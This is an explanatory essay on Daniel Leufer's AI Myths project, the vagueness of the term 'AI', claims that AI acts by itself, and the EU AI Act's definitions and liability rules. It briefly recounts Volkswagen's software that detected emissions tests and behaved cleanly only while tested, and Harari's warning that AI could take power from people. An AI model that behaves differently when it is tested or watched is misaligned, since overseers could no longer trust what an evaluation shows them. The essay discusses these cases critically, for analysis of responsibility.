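# Daniel Leufer on the vague term "AI", the idea that AI acts by itself, and the EU AI Act's definition

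## Daniel Leufer, the AI Myths project and the AI Act

Daniel Leufer, a philosopher by training, is a policy analyst at Access Now, an international organisation that campaigns for human rights in digital technology. In 2020 he launched AI Myths, a website on eight common misconceptions about artificial intelligence. Two of these concern language. Leufer argues that the term "AI" has no clear meaning, and that speaking of AI as something that acts or decides by itself hides the people and institutions responsible.

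Both problems came up again in the European Union's general law on AI, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. Its drafters had to decide which software counts as AI before they could regulate it, and which people and companies would have duties under the law. Leufer was one of the analysts who followed the Act for Access Now, from before the first draft until the final deal.

### Career

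Leufer completed his doctoral thesis, *A Ship Bound to Shipwreck*, on the Czech phenomenologist Jan Patočka's philosophy of history, at KU Leuven in Belgium in 2018, according to researchportal.be's *Daniel Leufer*. He wrote it as part of a European research project on philosophy and the First World War, according to the Central and East European Society for Phenomenology's *Daniel Leufer*. He also belonged to the university's working group on the philosophy of technology.

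He entered technology policy through a fellowship from the Mozilla Foundation and the Ford Foundation, which ran from October 2019 to July 2020. Access Now hosted him during the fellowship and then hired him. As of December 2026 he is Senior Policy Analyst and Emerging Technologies Policy Lead in its Brussels office, and he sits on the Expert Group on AI Futures of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Access Now's page *Daniel Leufer* lists facial recognition and biometrics as his other main subjects. The page's items from 2026 include a series on the security weaknesses of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and a joint statement in which Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other signatories demanded an end to the use of AI in military targeting.

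### How AI Myths came about

The idea came from a meeting at RightsCon 2019 in Tunis, a digital rights conference that Access Now organises. Leufer described the meeting a year later in the Access Now blog post *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?*. People from civil society, governments, companies and international institutions had met to work out how to coordinate better on AI and human rights. They found that they were all held back by having to spend a great deal of time correcting misconceptions. For instance, they had to explain what the vague term "artificial intelligence" covered, or answer the claim that any regulation would kill innovation.

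The group drew up a list of the worst offenders. Leufer was applying for the Mozilla fellowship at the time and made the list his project. He then sent out a survey in which people could rank the myths and add their own, and he consulted further with those he expected to use the site. AI Myths' *The project* credits the survey and the consultations together with the final choice of eight:

- AI has agency
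- Superintelligence is coming soon
- The term AI has a clear meaning
- AI equals shiny humanoid robots
- AI can be objective or unbiased
- AI can solve any problem
- Ethics guidelines will save us
- We can't regulate AI

People who work on AI policy did most of the choosing, so the list reflects what got in their way, which may differ from what the public gets wrong. The topic of AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* drew some of the most votes in Leufer's survey, though it would hardly come up in a poll of newspaper readers. The issue was already in dispute. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group on AI, had accused that group of "ethics washing", meaning the use of vague voluntary principles to hold off binding law. Fanny Hidvégi of Access Now, whom Leufer thanks for guiding the project from its conception, sat on the same group.

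The site launched on 29 July 2020, although Alexa Steinbrück, the software developer who built it, wrote in *Talking about 'AI'* (2026) that she and Leufer launched it in 2019. The announcement in AI Myths' *News* is dated "Wednesday July 29th", which was a Wednesday in 2020 but a Monday in 2019, and the entry in Mozilla Foundation's *AI Myths* (2020) has the full date. Steinbrück was probably thinking of when the work began, since the Tunis meeting and the start of the fellowship were both in 2019.

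Leufer initiated the AI Myths site and took responsibility for its remaining faults. Zuzana Liptakova designed it. Steinbrück commented on drafts and made two interactive tools, one that swaps "AI" for other terms in a sentence and one that rewrites misleading headlines. Two students from Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, Rachel Jang and Kathryn Mueller, wrote parts under their own names, and Leufer edited them. Jang wrote the discussion of legal personality on the page about agency. She also addressed the complaint that politicians know too little about the technology to govern it, on the page *We can't regulate AI*, and Mueller wrote that page's part on innovation. Leufer wrote the page on the term "AI", which he refers to as his own discussion in his blog post.

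Access Now has its own official positions. In 2020, for example, it told the European Commission to ban applications of AI that are incompatible with fundamental rights. Leufer reports and supports that position, but it is the organisation's, and AI Myths is not the source for it.

### The method

The AI Myths website states at the outset that none of its eight myths has a simple refutation. Each essay corrects the obvious errors, introduces more complex perspectives and then refers readers to a bibliography. Leufer also argued for the project in *Why We Need to Bust Some Myths about AI* (2020), an opinion piece in the academic journal *Patterns*.

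AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, for example, begins with the question of what superintelligence would be. Exceeding human ability at one task cannot be enough, because a pocket calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore reserves the word for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general domains.

The essay then discusses the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 because a machine would by then pass a valid Turing test. In that test, a person exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if it convinces the tester that it is human. Equating a pass with human-level intelligence is an obvious error, since a machine could pass because it was built only to deceive testers. The essay also cites a broader counterargument from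 the machine learning researcher François Chollet, that intelligence always fits particular problems and a particular environment, so more computing power alone would not produce general intelligence. It ends by conceding that nobody can definitively refute speculation about superintelligence.

Part of that essay is out of date because it relied on the observation that only narrow AI existed, meaning systems that could do one task and failed if that task changed even slightly. Steinbrück describes the large models of 2026 as capable of a wide range of tasks, and she counts this among their differences from older systems. Chollet's argument is weaker too, because he had cited the extreme specialisation of every existing AI system as evidence for it. The point about the Turing test is unaffected because it does not depend on the state of the technology.

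The method suits some topics better than others. Deciding whether an article about insurance software should carry a picture of a robot doesn't require philosophy. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots* says to use such pictures only for articles about humanoid robots. The essay also raises a harder question, which is whom these pictures leave out. It cites the researcher Beth Singler, who collected 79 versions of a popular image in which a human hand reaches towards a robot's. The human hand was white in all 79 and male in 78.

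### Machine learning, rules and automated decisions

Discussing the term "AI" requires some narrower terms. A spam filter is a common example of machine learning. A developer collects thousands of emails that people have already marked as junk or wanted. An algorithm, which is a fixed procedure for calculating something, processes them and adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs mostly match the human labels. The model can then sort emails that were not in the collection. The algorithm derives from the examples which mixture of words and links indicates junk, without a programmer ever writing it down.

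In a rule-based system, a programmer writes the rules. Steinbrück's example is a tool that syncs two calendars. If someone adds an appointment to one, the tool copies it to the other, and if someone deletes it, the tool deletes the copy. She says this software sounds like AI but isn't. But by her own account of the field's history, AI researchers once believed that intelligent behaviour could come only from rules, logic and databases of knowledge, which makes the line harder to draw. They built "expert systems" on that principle, and some are still in use. So whether a rule-based program counts as AI or as ordinary code depends on who is talking and about what.

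An automated decision system can be rule-based or use machine learning, because the term describes the job software does rather than how it works inside. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* follows AI Now, a research institute, in defining it as a system that uses automated reasoning to aid or replace a decision process that humans would otherwise carry out. The institute's example is a program that uses pupils' preferences to assign them to schools. Such a program might follow an order of priority that officials wrote (children with siblings at the school first, then distance from the school, then a lottery), or it might use a model derived from past data. A child who misses a place may not be able to tell which method was used.

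### How the EU made the AI Act

In the EU's ordinary procedure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law and sends it to the European Parliament, whose members are elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, which is made up of national government ministers. Each works out its own version. Negotiators for the two then bargain over a common text, with the Commission taking part, and the law passes only if Parliament and the Council both adopt the result. The AI Act is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and its draft of the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023 and adopted the law in 2024.

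In a February 2024 interview on the podcast The Good Robot, *The EU AI Act Part 1*, Leufer stressed that the Commission's departments have conflicting aims, so even its first public text is a compromise. Someone inside the Commission leaked a draft of the white paper that discussed a ban on facial recognition and, according to Leufer, knew that the published version would leave it out. The leak gave campaigners useful evidence that the idea had support within the Commission. Leufer's colleague Caterina Rodelli said that the draft Act contained four bans and that Parliament later added more, including one on software said to read people's emotions. She said the Council resisted because governments wanted more room for their police and migration authorities.

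Leufer gives emotion recognition as an example of successful lobbying. Policymakers kept telling Access Now and its allies that the technology helped autistic people to understand others. Through the European Disability Forum, the campaigners reached organisations representing autistic people, who replied that they did not need it and that the idea was insulting because it treated their way of expressing emotion as wrong. The campaigners strengthened their position and took that answer back to the policymakers. They won part of what they wanted, as the final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons, but leaves it legal elsewhere.

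In the same interview, Leufer said that "innovation" is as troublesome a word as "artificial intelligence", because it can mean anything new or only something new and good. He said opponents of regulation switch between the two meanings as it suits them, and he responds by asking whether they also want innovation in chemical weapons.

### What the Act does

The Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system, which depends on whether the software infers from its input how to produce its output. For these systems, the Act as adopted in 2024 sets duties according to risk. It bans a short list of practices and places its main duties on high-risk systems. Most of these are classed as high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as sorting job applicants or judging whether someone is creditworthy. Some other systems, such as chatbots, carry only a duty to let people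 know they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining systems carry few or no duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

The duties fall on people and organisations, chiefly the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. When a company sells credit-scoring software to a bank, the company, as provider, has to manage the risks, check the quality of its data, document how the system works, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The bank, as deployer, has to follow the instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, monitor the results and, for credit scoring, assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system.

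A provider can also avoid the main duties for a listed use by concluding that its system poses no significant risk. It must then register the system in a public EU database under Article 49(2). A proposed amendment known as the AI Omnibus would have deleted that requirement. A group of organisations and individuals protested in an open letter of February 2026, which Access Now lists on Leufer's page, arguing that without registration providers could get around the Act's core obligations.

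Jang wrote in 2020 that lawmakers need not understand a technology to regulate what it does to people. Her example was the US Congress, which in 1887 required railway fares to be "reasonable and just" without knowing how a steam engine worked. Annex III follows that advice by listing uses, whatever the technique. But a system must first meet the Act's definition of AI, which does depend on technique. Steinbrück therefore claims too much by putting automated decision systems as a class in the high-risk category. If the bank refused the same applicant using a formula its staff had written entirely by hand, the AI Act might not apply at all, and the applicant would have to turn to data protection or consumer law instead.

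## The argument that "AI" has no clear meaning

Leufer's page on the term in AI Myths starts from the range of things people call "AI", from a robot that assembles mediocre pizzas to imagined superintelligences that colonise the universe. He thinks the vagueness of "AI" does more damage than that of many other words, though he concedes that trying to define vague words exactly is often pointless, since people can buy a chair without a definition of "furniture". It causes trouble for lawmakers, which he illustrates with the European Commission's 2020 white paper, and for buyers too. The term sounds futuristic, so a crude product looks advanced when its seller calls it AI. Buyers who hear that a product uses machine learning can find out what machine learning does badly and ask about that, but "advanced artificial intelligence" doesn't tell them what to ask.

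This argument relies on the breadth and prestige of the word "AI". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, separate several things that people conflate when they call the word vague. Speakers apply it to different objects at different times, they share no test for what qualifies, and the objects may have no common nature. None of these implies the others. Calling a system AI also praises it, by suggesting that it is sophisticated or has some authority. Leufer's argument requires only the shifting use and the praise. Even if everyone agreed on a broad definition, a company could still profit from the reputation of someone else's very different system.

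### Predictim

Leufer's main example is Predictim, an American start-up that rated babysitters from their social media posts. Its chief executive said that ordinary background checks missed things, and that a seemingly loving carer with a clean record could still be abusive. The company offered parents "advanced artificial intelligence" as the solution, at $24.99 a scan. *Wanted*, Drew Harwell's Washington Post report from November 2018, describes one mother's experience. Predictim rated her 24-year-old sitter a very low risk for drug abuse but, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, gave her a 2 for bullying and for having a bad attitude, without explaining why. The mother had trusted the sitter but began to doubt her. The sitter, who thought she had only agreed to let the parents look at her accounts, never received the results.

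Leufer restates Predictim's pitch by naming the techniques involved. The company used natural language processing, software that handles human language, to scan posts, and computer vision, software that analyses images, to scan photographs. He adds that such tools had known flaws. Language software missed irony and context, and it had repeatedly flagged posts by African Americans as inappropriate. An image system used by British police mistook sand dunes for nudity. "Bullying" and "attitude" also have no agreed boundaries that software could detect.

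When the product is described this way, people can ask who decided which example posts counted as disrespectful, whether the software scores some dialects more harshly, how often it is wrong, and how a parent would find out. They can also ask whether anyone has shown that people who make rude jokes online take worse care of children.

A reporter for Gizmodo, in *Predictim Claims Its AI Can Flag 'Risky' Babysitters*, asked the founders some of these questions. They said their software turned the words of a post into numbers representing the words' context. A neural network then classified the post as aggressive, polite and so on, and further models converted those results into risk scores. They claimed that the software could understand sarcasm, but refused to say where their training data came from. The reporter scanned seven people. His babysitter, who is black, scored 3 out of 5 for disrespect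 because of jokes about subjects such as a television drama and the legal system. His son's godfather, a white comedian whose feed was full of obscenities about politicians, scored 2. The scans showed that the scores made little sense, but they did not establish racial bias, because another black friend received the lowest risk rating.

Predictim's executives, however, had already told Harwell that they used language-processing algorithms and computer vision, and naming these techniques did not make them sound less confident. Scans of people the reporter knew exposed the product's flaws. Leufer's rewriting persuades mostly through the facts he adds about how these tools fail, and naming the technique helps because people then know where to look for such facts. Facebook and Twitter blocked Predictim's access after the publicity, according to Privacy International's *Predictim offers US parents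 risk analysis of babysitters*, and the company later shut down.

### Where the name came from

The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Ten men were to spend two months working from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal did not define intelligence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to the proposal's practical purpose, which was to secure money. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the name a marketing term from its first use. McCarthy's group wanted to work on problems as different as programming languages and artificial neurons, and needed a label that would cover them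 all and appeal to a funder. The group also wanted to separate its work from cybernetics, the rival study of control and feedback associated with Norbert Wiener.

Two of the workshop's participants, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, disliked the name. They proposed "complex information processing" and kept using it for years. Leufer cites the researcher David Leslie, who suspects that "artificial intelligence" won because it was easier to sell. Leslie wonders whether Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* would have done as well under the title *Super Complex Information Processing Systems*. Leufer admits that a duller name might also have drawn less interest to the field. Pablo Sanguinetti, in *Why the Term 'Artificial Intelligence' Is Misleading*, mentions a 2016 Stanford report that similarly suggested the term's vagueness may have helped the discipline grow.

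A term's origin in a sales pitch doesn't make it meaningless 70 years later. "Big Bang" began as a phrase in a radio talk and now names a well-defined theory. The Dartmouth history is more useful for showing that "AI" originally described a field's aim. People now apply the term to individual products, which can meet that aim fully, partly or not at all.

The boundary has also moved over time because of what researchers call the AI effect. People treat a task as a sign of intelligence until computers can do it. Beating a chess grandmaster seemed a pinnacle of intellect until the computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with saying that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Marketers do the opposite when they apply the label to software that has worked for decades. The AI effect seems weaker in 2026, since people still call chatbots AI after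 four years of everyday use. Steinbrück observes that most people who say "AI" now mean chatbots and image generators.

### Swapping the word

Leufer's first remedy is to name the specific technique. A company that claims to determine personality with "artificial intelligence" should say "natural language processing" instead. He also suggests replacing "AI" with "machine learning". If the sentence then stops making sense, it probably made little sense before. For writers who want to avoid technical detail, he offers "automated decision system", "computational statistics" or "computer program".

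Steinbrück gives a typical survey question of 2026 that is good for trying this swap: "Which companies in Germany are already using AI?" If "computer programs" replaces "AI", the answer is practically all of them. With "machine learning", it is still a very large number, since a spam filter counts. With "automated decision systems", it includes banks that score loan applicants and employers that screen job applications with software, even if staff wrote all the rules. The survey's author probably meant chatbots and similar tools, for which Leufer's list from 2020 has no term. The swap shows that the question has several answers, but not which one was intended.

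In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the software developer Simon Willison objected to this sort of correction. He had spent a year writing "large language models" and had to explain the phrase at the start of every article. He agreed that people overestimate these systems and rely on them for decisions they shouldn't make, but he doubted that refusing the word "AI" would help. Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he accepted that there are many good arguments against the term, apologised for dismissing them, and described his own use of it as a personal decision.

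Willison and Leufer therefore have little to disagree about, since Leufer put "AI" in the name of his own website and offers the swap as an exercise. They do disagree about whether having to explain unfamiliar technical terms is a drawback. Willison thinks it is, while Leufer sees it as a benefit, because a writer who has to explain natural language processing will tell readers something about how it works. This may be optimistic, since Predictim's founders used the technical vocabulary to reassure people.

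Researchers can test whether plainer words make people more sceptical. In the first of two experiments in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) had 397 people each rate a system identified only by one of ten names. Participants saw "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the others, and as more competent than "machine learning" or "automated system". This supports Leufer's claim about prestige. However, the name made no significant difference when participants judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as medical diagnosis.

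In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision made either by a manager or by software under one of six names. The decision was either to assign maintenance work in a factory or to evaluate a call-centre employee from the content and tone of his calls. Overall, people trusted the software more when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". For evaluating the employee, which is close to what Predictim did, "sophisticated statistical model" drew the most favourable answers of the six. Leufer's term "computational statistics" might therefore have made Predictim easier to sell. The word "sophisticated" may explain some of the effect, and the experiments predate ChatGPT, but they give no reason to assume that people judge software more soberly when it has a plainer name.

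The substitutes for "AI" have their own faults. "Computer program" covers all software, so it doesn't distinguish a calendar from an AI agent, which can operate a computer or control someone's accounts. An employer who hears that "a computer program" will manage the office inbox may expect it to follow fixed steps, and so may never ask what else it could do with that access. Deflating slogans such as "glorified autocomplete" carry a similar risk. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes how they can turn into folk theories, the informal explanations people use to decide how to treat a technology.

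"Machine learning" is narrower than "AI", but it leaves out rule-based systems, so a complaint about "machine learning" in lending would miss a bank that uses a handwritten formula. Software that doesn't learn can also mislead people. ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, followed simple rules, such as swapping pronouns and turning statements into questions. Bender recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

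"Automated decision system" covers both kinds of loan software but doesn't suit a chatbot that writes essays. Leufer likes the term because it reminds people that software is taking over a human judgement. If humans are poor at predicting whether two people would make a good couple, he asks, why would an automated version be any better? It might be, since chess programs beat the people who write them. The question is worth putting to the company selling the system, but only evidence about the system's predictions can answer it.

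### Which limits of machine learning still hold

Leufer recommends the term "machine learning" partly because the technology's limits were well known, and his page lists them. Machine learning needs large amounts of data, which makes rare events hard to predict. It is also fragile, so even a slight change of task can mean retraining a model from scratch, and training can take enormous resources.

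The claim about retraining no longer holds for large models, and neither does the superintelligence essay's point about narrow AI. A user can give a chatbot a new task by typing a new instruction, and a company can adapt an existing model with some further training. The page's remark that language software can't appreciate irony is also out of date. The models of 2026 can usually identify a sarcastic post and explain the joke. Bender denies that language models understand anything, but this ability is what a babysitter would need from a system like Predictim's.

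The points about data and cost are still true of the largest models, which Steinbrück says cost several hundred million dollars each to develop. But they were never true of machine learning as a whole. She also describes small models that need little data or energy and run inside a phone or a pendant that detects falls. "Machine learning" is too broad a term for a single list of weaknesses, the same complaint Leufer himself makes about "AI".

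His doubts about predicting people's behaviour have held up better. In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) call the progress of generative AI, which produces text or images, genuine and remarkable, but say that predictive AI often doesn't work at all. They imagine three defendants of the same age with the same criminal record and family background. One is remorseful, another was wrongly arrested and the third intends to offend again. A risk tool given only their age, record and family background scores all three the same. A larger model wouldn't help, because the data doesn't include what distinguishes them. Similarly, software that correctly interpreted every joke a babysitter had posted would still have no information about how she treats a baby.

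### How specific to be

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the term "AI" to "vehicle" in a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any form of transport. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When rockets improve, customers call their car dealer to ask about the faster models. "Vehicle" has a clear meaning, so the comparison supports the complaint that "AI" is too broad better than the claim that it has no meaning.

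Bender explains how companies profit from the confusion. Chatbots produce fluent text on almost any subject, and people readily imagine a mind behind it. Because the same label covers other software, sellers can create that impression of unrelated products, including ones that supposedly recognise criminals by their faces. She concludes that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and she declines to define it. She also claims that the systems under the label are all separate and built for one purpose. This claim is weaker than it once was, because a single large model can now translate, write code and describe pictures, though loan software is still a separate system with one purpose.

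Critics of the industry use the term "AI" just as loosely. Luccioni and LaCroix write that at protests against AI, some posters show killer robots, while others show surveillance cameras or figures for how much water chatbots use. They argue that attacking all of this as one thing supports the companies' claim that AI is a single, immensely powerful technology.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) want to remove the term from debate as far as possible, because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. Their military examples show why naming the technique may not be enough. MetaConstellation, an intelligence platform from the company Palantir, combines computer vision, language processing, alerts triggered by rules that users write, and a tool for asking questions in plain English. A critic would have to say which part they meant and what an army was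 using it for. Wood and colleagues still had to adopt a working definition of "AI" to explain what their article was about.

Steinbrück looks for a middle way between using one word for everything and discussing every system separately. She distinguishes generative AI from decision systems, and products from the technology inside them. OpenAI chooses whether ChatGPT stores what its users type, so a complaint about that should name the product rather than language models. In a comment he contributed to her essay, Leufer says that people need to be as specific as their point requires in its context. This is more flexible than a list of substitute terms. Someone objecting to the energy used in training can say "large language models", and a rejected loan applicant can say "automated decision system" without knowing how it works. "AI" is specific enough for a history of the research field that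 McCarthy named.

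## The argument that AI does not act by itself

Leufer's page on agency in AI Myths opens with several headlines, including Fast Company's "AI can now design cities, but should we let it?" The story was about researchers who used machine learning to analyse survey data on which pictures of streets people found beautiful or ugly, and to edit pictures of the ugly streets to look more like the popular ones. Leufer rewrites the headline to credit the researchers, who have a program that analyses people's tastes and can assist city planners.

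This changes the meaning of the question "should we let it?" Readers who have put up with bad planning by humans may be curious to let AI try. Leufer expects that they would be warier if they heard that some people claimed to have a really good computer program for designing cities. They might ask who rated the streets. If the raters were mostly young, white and middle class, planners who followed their taste could end up furthering gentrification. He thinks people won't ask this about designs that "an AI" supposedly produced by itself.

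Leufer is guessing how readers would react, and the experiments by Langer and colleagues suggest that plainer words don't always make people more sceptical. His rewritten headline also does more than mention the researchers, because it reduces "design cities" to analysing preferences. "Researchers can now design cities with AI" would mention them but still exaggerate what they had made, so some of the wariness he expects would come from correcting the exaggeration. But readers can only ask about the raters if they know that people did the rating, and the original headline doesn't mention them.

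### Hidden decisions and hidden work

Leufer objects to such phrasing mainly because it hides human decisions. He quotes a list of them from the article *Black-boxed politics*. Someone chose the data, someone kept the system's objective even though a fair outcome proved impossible, and someone put the system into use despite its bias. Someone also decided to automate the task in the first place. People who overlook these choices come to see the system as a finished product that turns data into objective results.

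Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, call this "sociotechnical blindness". They recommend thinking of an AI system as a sociotechnical ensemble, the software together with the people and arrangements that make it work. Their example is a military drone with a program that selects targets. People still decide when to launch it, what information to give it and when to call it back, and a strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one.

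Describing AI as acting by itself can also hide human labour. The writer Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation" for supposed automation that depends on unnoticed human work, such as customers scanning their own groceries or a "virtual assistant" that is really a person. Leufer adds the badly paid workers who label data and the people who clean up after algorithmic errors. He also describes reviewers who listened to samples of voice assistant recordings to find the devices' mistakes, and who heard drug deals, couples having sex and conversations with doctors.

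These cases differ in how much the machine does. A person who secretly types an assistant's replies does the whole job. The reviewers checked and improved software that did answer people, so their work shows that the product depended on humans, even though the software did some of the work.

Instead of "robots are taking our jobs", Taylor suggests saying that capitalists, to get even richer, are investing in robots designed to weaken and replace workers. Her version names the people who make the decision, but it also gives them a motive, which would need separate evidence. Employers may automate for different reasons, such as to weaken a union or to fill a job nobody applied for.

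### Four meanings of "AI did it"

Someone who says that AI did something may mean that it caused an effect, that it pursued a goal, that it deserves blame or praise, or that it is a legal person. A case in Johnson and Verdicchio's *AI, agency and responsibility* (2018) helps to separate these meanings. In 2015 American regulators discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, emissions could be 40 times the legal limit. The software had a real effect, since the fraud was impossible without it. But as far as Johnson and Verdicchio know, nobody suggested that the software was responsible. People debated the responsibility of the engineers who wrote it and the managers who had set the targets.

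Leufer accepts that AI systems cause effects, which is why he worries about biased ones, but he denies that they act of their own accord and from their own desires. Pursuing a goal requires less than that. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a set of capacities that a system can have to different degrees, including having goals, planning, learning from results and working without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner has several of these capacities to a small degree. A driverless taxi has more agency, because it works out the route and avoids accidents without consulting anyone, but the passenger chooses the destination. According to Chai and Railton, people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, while the systems form plans and intermediate goals.

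Leufer's argument is compatible with this, since he says that people program and calibrate systems to achieve certain results. He also repeats the website Skynet Today's advice that journalists should not imply autonomy "where there is none", which leaves open that some systems have it. He can therefore deny that AI is morally responsible without denying that it can pursue a goal. The page's section on law also argues that AI should not be a legal person.

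Leufer argues that people remain responsible because every AI output results from human decisions. This reason isn't enough by itself, since parents' decisions shape their children, who nevertheless answer for themselves as adults. Johnson and Verdicchio give a better reason, which is that people hold each other responsible to influence behaviour. Responsibility should therefore fall on whoever can prevent the harm. Blaming Volkswagen's software would have given nobody at Volkswagen a reason to act differently.

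### Inventors and electronic persons

In the page's section on legal personality, Rachel Jang mainly discusses DABUS, an AI system. Its developer, Stephen Thaler, named it in patent applications as the inventor of a drinks container and a flashing emergency light. The European and British patent offices refused the applications. Jang remarks that granting DABUS a patent sounds much less plausible if people call it a computer program that uses advanced statistical methods.

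Thaler later lost in most of the higher courts. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being. The UK Supreme Court agreed in December 2023 and also rejected his claim that owning DABUS entitled him to the patents. In Australia a judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, though its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention is new. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. This wording is close to what Leufer recommends, since it makes a person the subject and still mentions the machine.

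These courts were interpreting patent laws, and the British judges expressly left open whether the law should protect inventions generated by machines. As Jang points out, companies, states and some rivers are legal persons, and a river has no intelligence, so the fact that DABUS is only a statistical program doesn't settle the matter either. Her more serious objection is that a company could let its system take the blame for harm, and if the system had no money, the victims would get nothing.

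The European Parliament came close to this idea in 2017, when it asked the Commission to consider making robots "electronic persons" where they take autonomous decisions. More than 150 AI experts signed an open letter against the proposal. They objected that it overrated what robots could do and were concerned about liability. The Commission left electronic personhood out of its AI strategy, and in October 2020 Parliament itself proposed rules that began from the principle that AI systems have no legal personality.

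Jang also reports the law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that no reform is necessary. Under American law, an agreement can require a company to do whatever an algorithm determines, so software could already exercise some of the rights of a legal person through the company. She notes that this view has gained little authority.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can try to deny responsibility for its software even without a new law. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full price and then applied for the reduction, but the airline refused because another page on its website ruled out claims after travel.

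In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

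The case confirms Jang's fear that companies will try to evade responsibility in this way, and supports her view that existing law can often deal with such attempts. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, but this didn't matter because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. However, the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The facts were also simple, since Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own published policy.

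### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. If a machine continues to learn after it is sold, neither its maker nor its owner can predict how it will behave. He concluded that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed, and he called this the "responsibility gap". In his example, a robot dog called AIBO might learn that galloping saves battery power, gallop around the apartment and injure a small child. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave it the ability to gallop and the goal of saving power should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

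This works for the robot dog because anyone can foresee that a running machine might hit a child. It works less well for software that can take on almost any task, since its designers would have to foresee every possible harm. Johnson and Verdicchio thought that a system's design kept surprises within narrow limits. For instance, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot picked up racial slurs from users, but it could only tweet and could not learn to access someone's bank account. The limits are much wider for an AI agent of 2026, which can write and run programs.

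Jang answers with two existing legal doctrines that can make someone pay for harm they didn't foresee. Under strict product liability, the supplier of a defective product pays for the damage it causes, even if the supplier was careful. Jang suggests courts could call an AI system defective if its error rate is unacceptable. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrongdoing, as an employer is for an employee's. She would make the owner of an AI system liable in the same way.

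The EU has since extended strict liability through its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which counts software as a product. Courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They apply to injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help someone who, like Moffatt, had lost only money. Jang's test may also leave people harmed by a system's errors without a claim, if those errors are few enough to be acceptable.

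Vicarious liability is hard to reconcile with the rest of the page. An employer is usually liable because an employee did something wrong, so a court would have to treat software as capable of wrongdoing, and Leufer objects to describing AI that way. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, see no danger in that. They argue that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without making the system a person or giving it moral standing, and that humans would remain responsible.

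Both doctrines determine who pays, but Matthias asked who deserves blame. Part of the answer is that people can blame a company for taking the risk of releasing a system it knows it can't predict, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm.

### What AI agents change

AI agents carry out many-step tasks and choose most of the steps themselves, which makes it harder to argue that only people act. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the strongest claim that AI acts by itself, saying on The Daily Show that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". He called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and warned that it could take power away from people.

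In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) replied that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on and regulate its own conduct, and that machines can currently do none of these things. She therefore regards AI as an advanced tool that should remain under human control. In her view, talking about AI as a rival moves agency from people to machines, or more accurately to whoever designs and controls the machines.

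Harari and Margaryan mean different things by "agent". He requires only that a system make decisions and have new ideas, while she also requires intention and self-reflection. Forethought is the weakest part of her case, because AI agents do plan ahead. But Harari's warning doesn't imply that AI is responsible for anything. If a company's software can take decisions away from people, there is even more reason to hold the company responsible.

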